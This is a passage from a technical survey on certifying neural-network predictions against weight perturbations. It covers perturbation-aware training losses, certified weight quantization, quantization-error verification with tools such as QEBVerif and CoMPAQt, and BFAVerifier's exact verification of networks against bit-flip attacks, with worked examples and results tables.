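where the supremum runs over a class of networks with limits on their norms. The formula is this simple because Ψ is a product of $\|x\|_1$ and a factor that depends only on the weights. The random signs therefore act only on the input sizes, and their expected sum is at most the square root in the formula. If all inputs have the same size, the whole term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. (The last step of the proof seems to drop a factor of 2 here, which doesn't affect this rate.)

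The theorem is informative only if many margins exceed Ψ, and Ψ can be very large. The earlier network has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, absolute weights averaging 0.05 and an input norm of 100. If its largest output row sum is 1.6, a change of 0.01 in the first layer gives a Ψ of about 66. Any training example with a smaller margin counts as an error in $R_n$. If every example has a smaller margin, the theorem's upper bound on the error probability is above 1.

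Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that errors grow quickly through the layers and that training can use only small perturbations, yet they call their generalization bounds non-vacuous. As evidence, they report that certain products of norms fall as the training set grows under their own loss but rise under standard training. The decrease is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the full bound is below 1.

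### The training loss

The loss they actually train with has three parts:

$$\ell^* = \ell_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \max_{j \neq c} \eta_j + \mu \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k + C_k)$$

The classification loss $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is cross-entropy, which widens the margins but does not limit the error from perturbed weights. The λ term penalizes that error using $\eta_j$, the multi-layer bound on how much the margin over rival class $j$ can change. The μ term keeps row and column sums small because the generalization theorem contains their product. Tsai and colleagues also tried penalizing the logarithms of the sums, which add up to the logarithm of the product, and got similar and sometimes slightly better results.

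If the $\eta_j$ are valid, cross-entropy can rise by at most the largest of them, so with λ = 1 the classification loss plus the λ term would be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The sum is no longer an upper bound with the λ used in the experiments, which is about 0.01 or less. In the example network with its first layer perturbed by 0.05, the original loss is 0.127, the error bound is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, and the true worst-case loss is 0.139. The sum is 0.727 with λ = 1, well above the true worst-case loss, and 0.134 with λ = 0.0125, slightly below it.

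Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't make a network more tolerant. In a network without biases, halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged but halves the true tolerance. In the example, the first layer's tolerance would fall from 1 to 0.5, although the error bound would improve from 12ε to 6ε. The penalties help when they change the weights' relative sizes. Here they would shrink the weight of −5 on neuron 3, which accounts for most of the error bound but contributes nothing to the prediction.

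### Results under attack

Tsai and colleagues trained networks with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons and no biases on MNIST. They trained with ε = 0.01 for every layer, then attacked all the layers with 200 steps of weight PGD. Either penalty alone improved accuracy under attack, and the two together improved it more. With the best setting, λ = 0.0125 and μ = 0.045, the area under the curve of accuracy against ε was about twice that of the standard network. Larger or smaller coefficients did worse. An epoch of training took 6.7 seconds instead of 5.1.

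The appendix compares their loss with standard training and with plain adversarial weight training, which uses weight PGD as the inner step:

| Training method | ε = 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 19.0% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Plain adversarial weight training | 10% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Loss with both penalties | 80.3% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 39.6% |

Tsai and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that plain adversarial training on weights is ineffective. The network they trained this way is close to random guessing even at ε = 0.001, where the standard network still gets 70%, so it probably never learned the task. The appendix doesn't describe how the program updated the weights after each attack, and the fault may lie in this implementation rather than in the approach.

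The penalized network's results are also odd at the upper end, where accuracy hardly changes between ε = 0.01 and 0.02 even though the larger box contains far more damaging weights. This may be because the attack stopped making progress.

The evidence that the norm penalty narrows the generalization gap comes from networks trained on only 1,000 images. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack fell as μ rose, but test accuracy didn't rise steadily. At a test ε of 0.001, it was 67.9% without the penalty, 75.1% at μ = 0.004 and 72.5% at μ = 0.008. Tsai and colleagues also tried ordinary weight decay and concluded that only their penalty helps, but an ℓ2 penalty reached 74.7% at its best setting. An ℓ1 penalty with the same coefficients often prevented training from converging. However, the ℓ1 penalty adds up every weight in the network, while theirs counts one row and one column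 per layer, so equal coefficients don't make the two penalties equally strong.

Tsai and colleagues give no error bars over random seeds, and variation between runs may be larger than some of the differences they report. Their appendix has three tables, one for each kind of penalty, and all include μ = 0, where the kind of penalty makes no difference. At that setting, the three accuracies for networks trained at ε = 0.05 and attacked at 0.001 are 68%, 38% and 66%.

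On CIFAR-10, they trained a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, again at ε = 0.01. Robustness cost much more accuracy here (μ is 0.0001 in all the penalized networks):

| Training method | No attack | ε = 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.7% | 13.1% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.00045 | 47.3% | 36.8% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| λ = 0.0005 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 30.2% | 11.5% |
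| λ = 0.0006 | 38.2% | 30.2% | 24.6% | 17.6% |

The penalized networks do far better under small perturbations. But at a quarter of the ε used in training, none of them reaches 18%, so the training value of ε does not predict what perturbations a network will tolerate.

The penalized MNIST network also lost less accuracy to quantization. Storing the weights in 2 bits lowered the standard network's accuracy by 85.1 percentage points and the penalized network's by 28.7. The training box can't directly explain this result. If the rounding followed the scheme described earlier, the step at 2 bits would equal the largest weight in the layer, and rounding could change a weight by half that amount. That change would stay within the box's limit of 0.01 only if no weight exceeded 0.02. More likely, the penalized network's weights are more concentrated, so a few large weights no longer make the rounding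 step coarse for the rest.

### What the faulty bound affects

Every accuracy above was measured under an attack, so it is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst weights in the box. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly for all weights in the box. The gap between the two can be large. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) uses a small convolutional network to illustrate why withstanding a PGD attack is not a true measure of robustness, although it studies changes to inputs rather than weights.

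The λ term relies on the multi-layer theorem, which can underestimate how far the margin falls. The training loss is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, even with λ = 1. The error can also misdirect training. In the network with the false certificate, the output layer's share of the bound ignores four neurons that a perturbation can switch on, so training can reduce this share without weakening them. The repair that sets negative weights to zero would fix this with almost no extra computation.

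The measured accuracies don't depend on the theorem, because weight PGD tests the trained network directly, whatever loss it was trained with. A penalty can improve robustness even if it isn't a valid bound.

The generalization theorem above isn't affected either, because it covers a single perturbed layer. The appendix extends it to several layers with a version of the surrogate loss that uses column sums of the raised weights. The proof of this extension relies on the faulty step, but the result still holds for ReLU networks. The absolute value of a raised weight is at least as large as any positive contribution the perturbed weight can make, so the column sums bound the hidden values.

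### Sharpness-aware minimization and related methods

Other methods perturb the weights during training without bounding the damage. Sharpness-aware minimization, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves the weights a short distance uphill along the gradient, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights, as in the one-weight example above. It is meant to improve accuracy on new data. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang published in 2020, alters the inputs and then the weights to make networks more robust to altered inputs. As Tsai and colleagues point out, both methods only approximate the worst case, so neither yields a certificate.

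*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) applies sharpness-aware minimization and training with random weight noise to analog hardware, where weights are never exact. The noise on each weight is a fixed fraction of its size, so a network can't gain tolerance just by scaling its weights up, as it could with a fixed perturbation size ε. The results are averages over ten noise samples and three trained networks, so they estimate performance under typical noise but can't rule out rare perturbations that cause failure.

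### Training on certified bounds

The linear and interval bounds for uncertain weights can also serve as training losses. For interval bounds, the program computes the cross-entropy from the lowest possible logit for the true class and the highest for every other class. This gives a differentiable upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example network with both layers perturbed by 0.2, the logit limits are 1.28 for A and 1.20 for B, which give a loss of 0.65. Using the smallest difference between the logits, 0.72, gives a tighter bound of 0.40. The loss with the original weights is 0.13.

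*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) uses interval bounds of this kind for networks that learn several tasks in turn. It limits forgetting by bounding the loss on a task over a region of weights. If later training keeps the weights inside that region, the loss on the earlier task can't exceed the bound.

Loose bounds become more useful when a network trains on them, because training favours weights for which the bounds are tight. Xu and colleagues saw a large effect when they certified sentiment classifiers against synonym substitutions, which change the input rather than the weights. Interval bounds could certify only 0.6% of test sentences for an ordinarily trained recurrent network with 84.9% accuracy. After training on interval bounds, accuracy was 81.3% and certified accuracy was 78.2%.

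For weight perturbations, Xu and colleagues trained networks with layers of 64, 64 and 10 neurons on 1% or 10% of the training images, using linear bounds on the loss. During training, the weights could move within ℓ2 balls whose radius grew to 0.1. Afterwards they measured the certified rise, an upper bound on how far the average training loss can increase. Because the size of the weights differs between networks, they set each layer's radius for this test to 1% of the Euclidean norm of its weights. The ranges cover three batch sizes:

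| Images | Share of training data | Certified rise, standard training | Certified rise, training on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 2.79 to 4.55 | 0.97 to 1.83 |
| MNIST | 1% | 2.96 to 4.77 | 0.95 to 1.44 |
| MNIST-Fashion | 10% | 7.89 to 9.60 | 1.81 to 2.49 |
| MNIST-Fashion | 1% | 6.43 to 9.55 | 1.79 to 2.52 |

Training on the bound makes the certified rise in loss two to five times smaller, but still too large to guarantee any accuracy. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so a bound on the average loss limits the number of errors only if the bound is below ln 2. The smallest certified rise in the table is 0.95. Many individual images may still be certifiable, but the average isn't enough to determine how many.

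The networks trained on the bound also tended to be more accurate on ordinary test images, especially when the training batches were very large. Xu and colleagues caution that side effects of the objective, rather than flatness itself, might explain the improvement.

A more direct test of certified training would perturb every layer and count the images certified before and after that training. ModelStar's counts cover only single perturbed layers and compare verification methods rather than training methods. Tsai and colleagues measure accuracy under attack, and Xu and colleagues measure a certified rise in loss, so neither experiment shows how much training can increase certified accuracy under weight perturbations.

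## Choosing quantized weights inside a certified region

Weng and colleagues use certified radii to choose a network's rounded weights, a method they call certified weight quantization. It searches for rounded weights that give a low training loss while keeping each layer's weights within a threshold of the originals. The threshold comes from the layer's certified radii.

### The grid and the threshold

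If a layer uses $d$ bits per weight, every rounded weight must be one of the following multiples of a step $q$:

$$-2^{d-2}q,\ \ldots,\ -q,\ 0,\ q,\ \ldots,\ 2^{d-2}q$$

The 4-bit grid has nine values, from $-4q$ to $4q$, and the 8-bit grid has 129, about half as many as ordinary 8-bit integers. Each layer has its own step $q$, and the scheme chooses both the step and the multiple of it used for each weight.

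The multiple with the lowest training loss need not be the nearest one. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 could become 0.3 or 0.4, but it could also become 0 or −0.2 if the loss favours it. Weng and colleagues therefore add a constraint for every layer $k$:

$$|\hat W^{(k)}_{i,j} - W^{(k)}_{i,j}| \le \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for all } i, j$$

To set $\varepsilon_k$, they compute the layer's certified radius for each of 100 training images, using the linear bounds for a single perturbed layer. They then take a percentile of the 100 radii, by default the median.

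### The three updates

Gradient descent can't search directly over whole numbers. Weng and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives the difficult parts of a problem separate copies of the variables and gradually pushes the copies to agree. They write the rounded weights as $qV$, where $V$ contains whole numbers, and introduce a continuous copy $G$ of $V$. A further matrix $U$ accumulates the disagreement between the two. Each round makes three updates:

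1. **Continuous copy.** Choose $G$ to minimize the training loss with weights $qG$, plus the penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|G - V + U/\rho\|^2$, where ρ sets how strongly the copies attract each other. Every entry of $qG$ must stay within $\varepsilon_k$ of the original weight. Projected gradient descent does this by moving any entry that leaves its allowed interval back to the nearest end.
2. **Step size.** Choose $q$ to minimize the loss with $G$ fixed, again keeping every entry of $qG$ within the threshold. If an original weight of 0.34 has a copy of 3.4 and the threshold is 0.03, then $q$ must lie between about 0.091 and 0.109.
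3. **Rounding.** Set each entry of $V$ to the whole number nearest to $G + U/\rho$, cut off at $\pm 2^{d-2}$. Then add $\rho(G - V)$ to $U$.

The published rounding formula has a minus sign before $U/\rho$, which must be a misprint because the formula as written doesn't minimize the stated objective. With that sign, a value of $V$ below $G$ would tend to move even lower in later rounds.

### Gains in accuracy

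Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers at 4, 6 and 8 bits. On an eight-layer network for SVHN, the constraint raised test accuracy by around 10 percentage points and brought it close to that of the original network. The choice of percentile hardly mattered, although accuracy fell slightly above the 90th. For a six-layer network at 6 bits, they also tried thresholds larger than any of the 100 radii:

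| Threshold | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest radius | 83.4% |
| Largest radius | 83.0% |
| 2 × largest | 82.7% |
| 5 × largest | 78.6% |
| 10 × largest | 76.1% |

The constraint also improved training accuracy on both MNIST-Fashion and SVHN. The problem has many local minima, and Weng and colleagues explain that the constraint can lead the search to a better one, even though adding a constraint can never lower the smallest achievable loss. Even without the constraint, their updates gave higher training accuracy than an earlier ADMM method by Leng and colleagues when both started from the same trained weights.

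### Does the certificate survive?

The median threshold exceeds the certified radius of about half the sampled images, so it gives those images no guarantee even if only one layer changes. Since different images may have small radii in different layers, fewer than half of the images may be covered in every layer. The certificates also do not cover images outside the sample.

The scheme also rounds every layer, and radii certified for one layer at a time don't guarantee robustness when all the layers change together, so even the smallest of the 100 radii isn't a safe threshold.

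In many layers the threshold is probably too small to satisfy at all. Suppose a layer's weights fill the range up to a largest value of $M$. Some weights then fall almost halfway between two multiples, so the step can be at most $2\varepsilon_k$, and the grid must still reach to within $\varepsilon_k$ of $M$. Both conditions hold only if

$$\varepsilon_k \ \ge\ \frac{M}{2^{d-1} + 1}$$

If $M$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.0008 at 8 bits. Here are the bits that the ten-layer SVHN network would need to meet its reported radii, if every layer had a largest weight of 0.1:

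| Layer | Certified radius | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| 8 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 |
| 9 | 0.0008 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 2 |

In an eight-layer network, four layers are further from the output than layer 7 is here, and their radii are probably even smaller. At 4 to 8 bits, the rounded weights of these layers can't satisfy the constraint unless the weights are tiny or happen to lie close to the grid.

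The rounding update can produce a multiple outside the threshold even when a permitted one exists, because only the updates of $G$ and $q$ enforce the threshold. With an original weight of 0.34, a step of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.05, for example, the copy may lie anywhere between 2.9 and 3.9. If it is 3.8 and $U$ is zero, it rounds to 4. This gives a weight of 0.4, a change of 0.06, although 0.3 was within the threshold.

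If $G$ and $V$ eventually agree exactly, the rounded weights satisfy the threshold, but they can't agree when no permitted multiple exists. Suppose the threshold is so small that the copy stays at 3.4 and the step at 0.1. Starting from $U = 0$, the rounding update produces 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 and repeats this cycle forever, so the final weight depends on when the program stops. *Toward Extremely Low Bit and Lossless Accuracy in DNNs with Progressive ADMM* (2019) extends an earlier ADMM framework to guarantee feasible solutions. Weng and colleagues describe no procedure for guaranteeing feasibility and do not report how far the final weights lie from the originals.

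The scheme therefore acts as a regularizer and gives no guarantee for the network it produces. The accuracy figures support this reading, since accuracy differs by only 0.4 points between a threshold at the smallest radius, which would protect all 100 images against a change in one layer, and a threshold at the largest, which would protect perhaps one. The benefit seems to come from staying close to weights that already work well. If all the percentiles lie far below half a step, they all keep the copy almost equally close to the original weights, which may be why the choice makes so little difference.

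The radii could still be useful for deciding how much each layer may change relative to the others. Testing this would require comparing them with thresholds chosen without certificates, such as a fixed fraction of each layer's largest weight. Weng and colleagues' article includes neither this comparison nor one with plain rounding to the nearest multiple.

### A valid certificate for rounding

A sound version would test the largest rounding errors of all layers together. In the example network, the margin on the input (1, 1) is at least $2 - 2\varepsilon_1 - 4.4\varepsilon_2$ when the first layer's weights change by up to $\varepsilon_1 \le 1$ and the second layer's by up to $\varepsilon_2 \le 0.5$. Set each layer's step so that the top of the grid matches its largest weight, 1.5 in the first layer and 5 in the second, and round every weight to the nearest multiple:

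| Bits | Half a step, first layer | Half a step, second layer | Guaranteed margin | Margin after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.313 | 0.44 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.625 | none | 2.81 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.25 | none | 0 |

The certificate guarantees that rounding to 5 bits preserves the prediction, without anyone having to round the weights first. At 4 bits, the ε-boxes contain weights that change the prediction, but running the rounded network once shows that its prediction stays the same. At 3 bits, the second-layer weights of 1 round to zero and the classes tie.

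### Bounding the quantization error over a region

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) compares the original and quantized networks over a whole region of inputs, whereas a single run checks only one input. A number β is a quantization error bound if the two networks' outputs differ by less than β for every input in the region. The quantized networks round the hidden values as well as the weights, and cap values at the largest storable number. In a small example from the paper, the largest error is 0.067, compared with 0.044 when only the weights are rounded.

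Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the results can overestimate the difference between them, because it ignores how closely the outputs track each other. Suppose a hidden value $h$ lies between 1 and 2, and rounding changes its weight from 0.853 to 0.85. The original product lies between 0.853 and 1.706 and the new one between 0.85 and 1.70, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference from −0.856 to 0.847. The actual difference is $-0.003h$, which lies between −0.006 and −0.003.

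QEBVerif therefore passes the difference itself through the network. If $\hat w$ and $\hat h$ are the quantized weight and hidden value, then

$$\hat w \hat h - w h = \hat w(\hat h - h) + (\hat w - w)h$$

The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers, and the second adds the error from this layer's weights. The method also adds half a step to account for rounding the new hidden value. It can bound these quantities with plain intervals or with linear formulas in the network's inputs. The linear formulas usually give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

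Zhang, Song and Sun tested five MNIST networks on 30 images each. Every pixel could vary by up to 3 of its 255 levels. The table gives the average width of the computed error interval for the predicted class's logit at 8 bits:

| Hidden layers | Separate bounds | Differences, intervals | Differences, linear formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 2 of 100 neurons | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 |
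| 3 of 100 neurons | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 |
| 2 of 512 neurons | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 |

The linear formulas help most in deeper networks, but their bounds widen with depth. For the largest network, rounding to 8 bits changed test accuracy only from 97.97% to 98.01%, so the bound width of 6.20 may greatly overstate the usual error.

When these bounds can't settle a question, QEBVerif translates both networks into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then searches for an input whose error reaches β. If none exists, the bound holds, so the method is complete as well as sound. Zhang, Song and Sun gave it an hour per question on four of the MNIST networks and one aircraft collision avoidance network, at 4 to 10 bits:

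| Method | Questions settled |
|---|---|
| Difference bounds alone | 60.19% |
| With the integer program | 85.67% |
| With difference bounds added to the program | 88.59% |

A small error can still change the predicted class. If every logit changes by less than β, the class is guaranteed to stay the same only if the original margin is at least 2β. The MNIST questions used β from 1 to 8, so the largest value would require a margin of at least 16. These questions also concern only the predicted class's logit, so the answers don't bound how much another class's logit could rise.

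Earlier tools such as ReluDiff also passed differences forward, but they couldn't handle rounded hidden values. The more recent *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to analysing the two networks separately. Its method describes the possible values much as ModelStar does, and uses one extra unknown to represent rounding and clipping together. Like QEBVerif's difference bounds, it gives a sound result in a single pass.

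*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) gives guarantees about the mean-square error instead. These can't certify a prediction, because a low average still allows a large error in an individual case. But the proof assistant Lean has checked many of the paper's statements, which helps guard against mistakes like the one in Tsai and colleagues' multi-layer theorem.

### Guaranteeing the original classification

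In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) present CoMPAQt, a tool that computes an upper limit, over all possible inputs, on how confident the quantized network can be when its class differs from the original network's. If the quantized network's confidence on a new input exceeds this limit, its class must match the original's. Otherwise the system has to check further.

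A small network in the paper illustrates such a disagreement. On the input (0.7, 0), the original network gives the first class a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.01. The 4-bit version rounds 0.7 up to 11/15 and a weight of 0.9 up to 14/15, which raises the first class's score to about 0.07 and changes the prediction. On (0.8, 0), both networks predict the first class, the quantized one by a wider margin.

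Exact analysis is expensive because an 8-bit quantized ReLU has 256 linear pieces instead of two. CoMPAQt encloses the steps in a parallelogram, so its limit may be higher than necessary but never too low. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose two ways to handle inputs below the limit:

| Correction | Agreement with the original | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Move to networks with more bits | 100%, guaranteed for every input | 3.8-fold |
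| Consult several low-bit networks | 99.994% on test inputs | 4.1-fold |

If none of the low-bit networks gives a guaranteed answer, the system returns an unguaranteed one and warns the user that it may differ from the original network's. Ordinary quantization used 1.4 times less computation than the fully guaranteed system but didn't always agree with the original, even on the test set. The guarantee covers only agreement with the original network, so the quantized system also reproduces that network's mistakes.

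### Verifying the rounded network directly

A user who cares only about the quantized network's behaviour can verify that network without reference to the original. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this with integer linear programming, which is sound and complete. It speeds up verification with bound propagation, which can find proofs quickly, and gradient-based search, which can find counterexamples.

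*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) points out that verifiers for ordinary networks don't suffice here because they ignore the rounding inside the network. It also proves that verification is PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than for ordinary networks, when the property can refer to individual bits. But a certificate needs only a linear comparison of logits, and *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verification of linear properties stays in NP, as it does for networks with exact arithmetic.

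## Exact verification against bit flips in quantized weights

A proof about a quantized network covers one exact set of stored weights, so it no longer applies if one of their bits flips. Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, a tool for proving that the prediction stays the same no matter which bits flip in any one parameter (a weight or a bias), up to a stated number of bits. The tool bounds the effects of flips with intervals and passes the undecided cases to an integer program. For ReLU networks, this combination is sound and complete.

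### One large change instead of many small ones

An ε-box wide enough to cover a sign flip is too wide to be useful because it lets every weight move as far as the flipped one. The overestimate grows with the number of inputs to a neuron. Suppose a layer's largest weight is $M$, and a neuron receives 1,000 inputs with an average absolute value of 0.5. One sign flip moves a weight by about $M$, so it typically shifts the neuron's pre-activation by about $0.5M$. In a box that includes that flip, the pre-activation can shift by $500M$, and every other neuron in the layer can shift as much at the same time.

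The example network shows the difference. If we store its weights in 8 bits, the step is 1.5/127 in the first layer and 5/127 in the second, and the network still predicts A on the input (1, 1). Of the 96 possible single flips, only three change the prediction:

| Weight | Stored integer | Flips that change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A's weight on neuron 1 | 25 | the sign bit, which gives −103 |
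| B's weight on neuron 1 | 0 | the bits worth 32 and 64 |
| The other ten | | none |

The sign bit is not always the dangerous one. In B's weight on neuron 1, flipping it gives −128, which only lowers B's logit.

All 48 single-bit flips in the first layer are harmless, but no ε-box certificate could prove this. The box must reach 128 steps to cover a sign flip, so it also includes lowering both weights of neuron 1 by 85 steps, which makes the classes tie. Two flips in the same weight can cause a tie. For example, flipping the sign bit and the bit worth 64 in a weight of neuron 1 changes it from 85 to −107, which switches the neuron off.

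### Tolerance to bit flips

Let $I$ be a set of inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most some amount. As before, an attack ρ flips up to $n$ bits in each of $m$ parameters. It changes the stored weights from $W$ to $W^\rho$. The network tolerates such attacks on $I$ if it keeps predicting class $c$:

$$\arg\max_j f_j(x; W^\rho) = c \quad \text{for every } x \in I \text{ and every attack } \rho$$

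When no bits are flipped, this is the usual problem of certifying a network against altered inputs. Zhang and colleagues' definition allows any condition on the inputs and outputs, so it also covers properties such as fairness.

For a network with $K$ parameters of $Q$ bits each, the number of possible attacks is

$$\binom{K}{m} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{Q}{i} \right)^{m}$$

One of the networks they tested has about 109,700 parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the formula gives:

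| Attack | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| One flip | 878,000 |
| Up to four flips in one parameter | 17.8 million |
| One flip in each of two parameters | 385 billion |

If the input is fixed and only one bit can flip, running the network once for each of the 878,000 possible flips is enough to check whether any of them changes the prediction, so no verifier is needed. The problem becomes hard when the input can vary, because each altered network then needs a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

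Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, though strictly this describes finding a failure, and proving tolerance is the complement. Given an input and the flipped bits, one can confirm a failure quickly by running the altered network. To show hardness, they place several copies of an ordinary network side by side and ask whether at least one copy always gives a correct answer. If an attack can't affect every copy, the answer depends only on whether the original network is robust, which is already hard to decide. The printed proof uses $n + 1$ copies but should use $m + 1$, since each of the $m$ altered parameters can disturb one copy. The printed number is still sufficient in the default case of $m = 1$.

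Verification is probably harder when weights vary continuously, as the ∀ℝ-completeness result mentioned earlier suggests. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* also proves that the corresponding problem of finding a failure is just as hard for networks without activation functions and for very narrow intervals, because unknown weights multiply unknown values. With bit flips, all the weights are constants once we choose which bits to flip.

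### Replacing flips with intervals

BFAVerifier examines one parameter at a time. It replaces the parameter with an interval containing every value that up to $n$ bit flips could produce. It then bounds the logits over the whole interval and input region at once, so one calculation can cover many attacks.

The tool first separates the possible values by sign. For the integer 85 from the earlier example, the positive values that a single flip can produce lie in an interval from 21 to 117, and the only negative value, −43, is a single point. One interval from −43 to 117 would include many values that no flip can produce, and its mixed signs would loosen the bounds further.

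Zhang and colleagues compute the bounds by extending DeepPoly, an earlier method for networks with fixed weights. DeepPoly works much like the linear bounds of Weng and colleagues, but the lower line for an undecided neuron has a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines.

The extension, called SymPoly, has to bound the product of an uncertain weight $w$ and a hidden value $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. Let $L(t)$ and $U(t)$ be the lower and upper lines around the ReLU, and let $w$ lie between $w_l$ and $w_u$. SymPoly uses these bounds on the product:

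| Sign of the weight | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $w_l \ge 0$ | $w_l\, L(t)$ | $w_u\, U(t)$ |
| $w_u \le 0$ | $w_l\, U(t)$ | $w_u\, L(t)$ |
| $w_l < 0 < w_u$ | $w_l\, U(t)$ | $w_u\, U(t)$ |

The bounds are valid because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For example, if the weight is positive, the product is smallest when the weight is $w_l$, and replacing the ReLU with its lower line can only reduce the product.

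Treating the weight and the ReLU together gives tighter bounds than treating them one after the other. Suppose $t$ lies between −1 and 2 and $w$ between 1 and 3. At $t = -1$, the true product is 0. The lower line is $L(t) = t$, so the table gives a lower bound of −1 there. If we first replaced the hidden value with anything between the two lines, it could be −1 at that point, and multiplying it by a weight of 3 would give a lower bound of −3.

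If the uncertain parameter is a weight on an input pixel, the product bounds are simpler because a pixel's brightness is never negative. An uncertain bias just adds its own range to the pre-activation.

If the bounds fail to prove that an interval is safe, BFAVerifier splits it at the midpoint, shrinks each part to the smallest interval containing its possible values, and tests the two separately. Suppose a 4-bit weight $w$ is stored as 0 with a step of 1, and the margin is $|w - 3| - 0.5$, which a small ReLU network can compute. A single flip can turn the weight into 1, 2, 4 or −8, and the margin is at least 0.5 for all four. But the interval from 0 to 4 includes 3, where the margin is −0.5, so no sound bound can prove it safe. Splitting gives an interval from 0 to 2 and the single value 4, and both pass.

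This procedure is sound because the intervals contain every value that the flips can produce, and the bounds hold for every weight in an interval and every input in the region. If the predicted class stays ahead under these bounds, no attack on that parameter can succeed. If every parameter passes, the network tolerates any attack on any one parameter. A failure is inconclusive, since the linear bounds on the ReLUs may be too loose even after the tool has reduced an interval to one value.

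### Choosing one flip in an integer program

BFAVerifier collects the parameters that did not pass and describes what remains as a mixed-integer linear program. For each of these parameters $w_i$, it lists the values $w_i^1, w_i^2, \ldots$ that up to $n$ flips could produce. Each value has a variable $\delta_i^j$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \sum_j (w_i^j - w_i)\, \delta_i^j, \qquad \sum_i \sum_j \delta_i^j = 1$$

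The second equation means that exactly one of these variables is 1, so one parameter takes one of its possible values and all the others keep their original ones. Further constraints describe the input region and the network, with another 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU to record whether it is active. The final constraints require the network to predict some other class.

A solver then searches for a solution, which would give an input and the bits to flip for a successful attack. If there is no solution, no attack on the listed parameters can succeed, and the intervals have already ruled out attacks on the rest. The program always includes a flip, so the unaltered network needs a separate proof of robustness. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used only input regions on which the network was robust before any flips.

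An uncertain weight still multiplies a hidden value here, yet all the constraints can be linear because each $\delta$ is either 0 or 1. If a hidden value $h$ lies between 0 and $u$, these inequalities force $p$ to equal $\delta h$:

$$p \ge 0, \qquad p \le u\delta, \qquad p \le h, \qquad p \ge h - u(1 - \delta)$$

The first two constraints leave only $p = 0$ when δ is 0, and the last two leave only $p = h$ when δ is 1. The weights in an ε-box vary continuously, so they have no such exact description.

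The integer program describes both the flips and the ReLUs exactly, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks. It could only approximate smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, with straight pieces, so Zhang and colleagues use intervals alone for networks with those functions. The integer program's proofs are exact only up to a small tolerance, because the solver, Gurobi, computes in floating point and accepts tiny violations of the constraints.

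### A 4-bit example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate bit flips with a small network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes and no biases. At 4 bits, the step is 0.1 in the hidden layer and 1/7 in the output layer:

| Layer | Row | Original weights | Stored integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | neuron 1 | (−0.7, −0.3) | (−7, −3) |
| Hidden | neuron 2 | (0.3, 0.7) | (3, 7) |
| Output | class 1 | (−1, 0) | (−7, 0) |
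| Output | class 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (6, −1) |

On the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons output 0 and 1. The logits are 0 and −1/7, so the network predicts class 1.

Memory stores the last weight, −1, as 1111. A single bit flip can turn it into −2, −3, −5 or 7. Flipping the sign bit gives 7, which corresponds to a weight of 1. Class 2 then has a logit of 1, and the network predicts class 2.

BFAVerifier would test the negative values together, as an interval from −5 to −1. Class 2's logit is then at most −1/7, so the interval passes. The value 7 is tested separately and fails. Since the input is fixed and nothing else is uncertain, changing the weight to 7 is a real attack.

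Checking all 32 single flips by hand reveals one more attack. Flipping the sign bit of class 1's second weight changes it from 0 to −8 and lowers that class's logit to −8/7, below −1/7. The integer program would therefore need eight variables to choose among four possible values for each of two parameters.

### Intervals compared with enumeration

Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST networks with three or five hidden layers of 10 to 1,024 neurons, and quantized each one to 4 bits and to 8 bits. The largest has about 6 million parameters. For each network they chose 20 images, and either kept the pixels fixed or let each pixel change by up to 2 or 4 (evidently on the usual scale of 0 to 255). The attacker could flip up to one, two or four bits in a single parameter.

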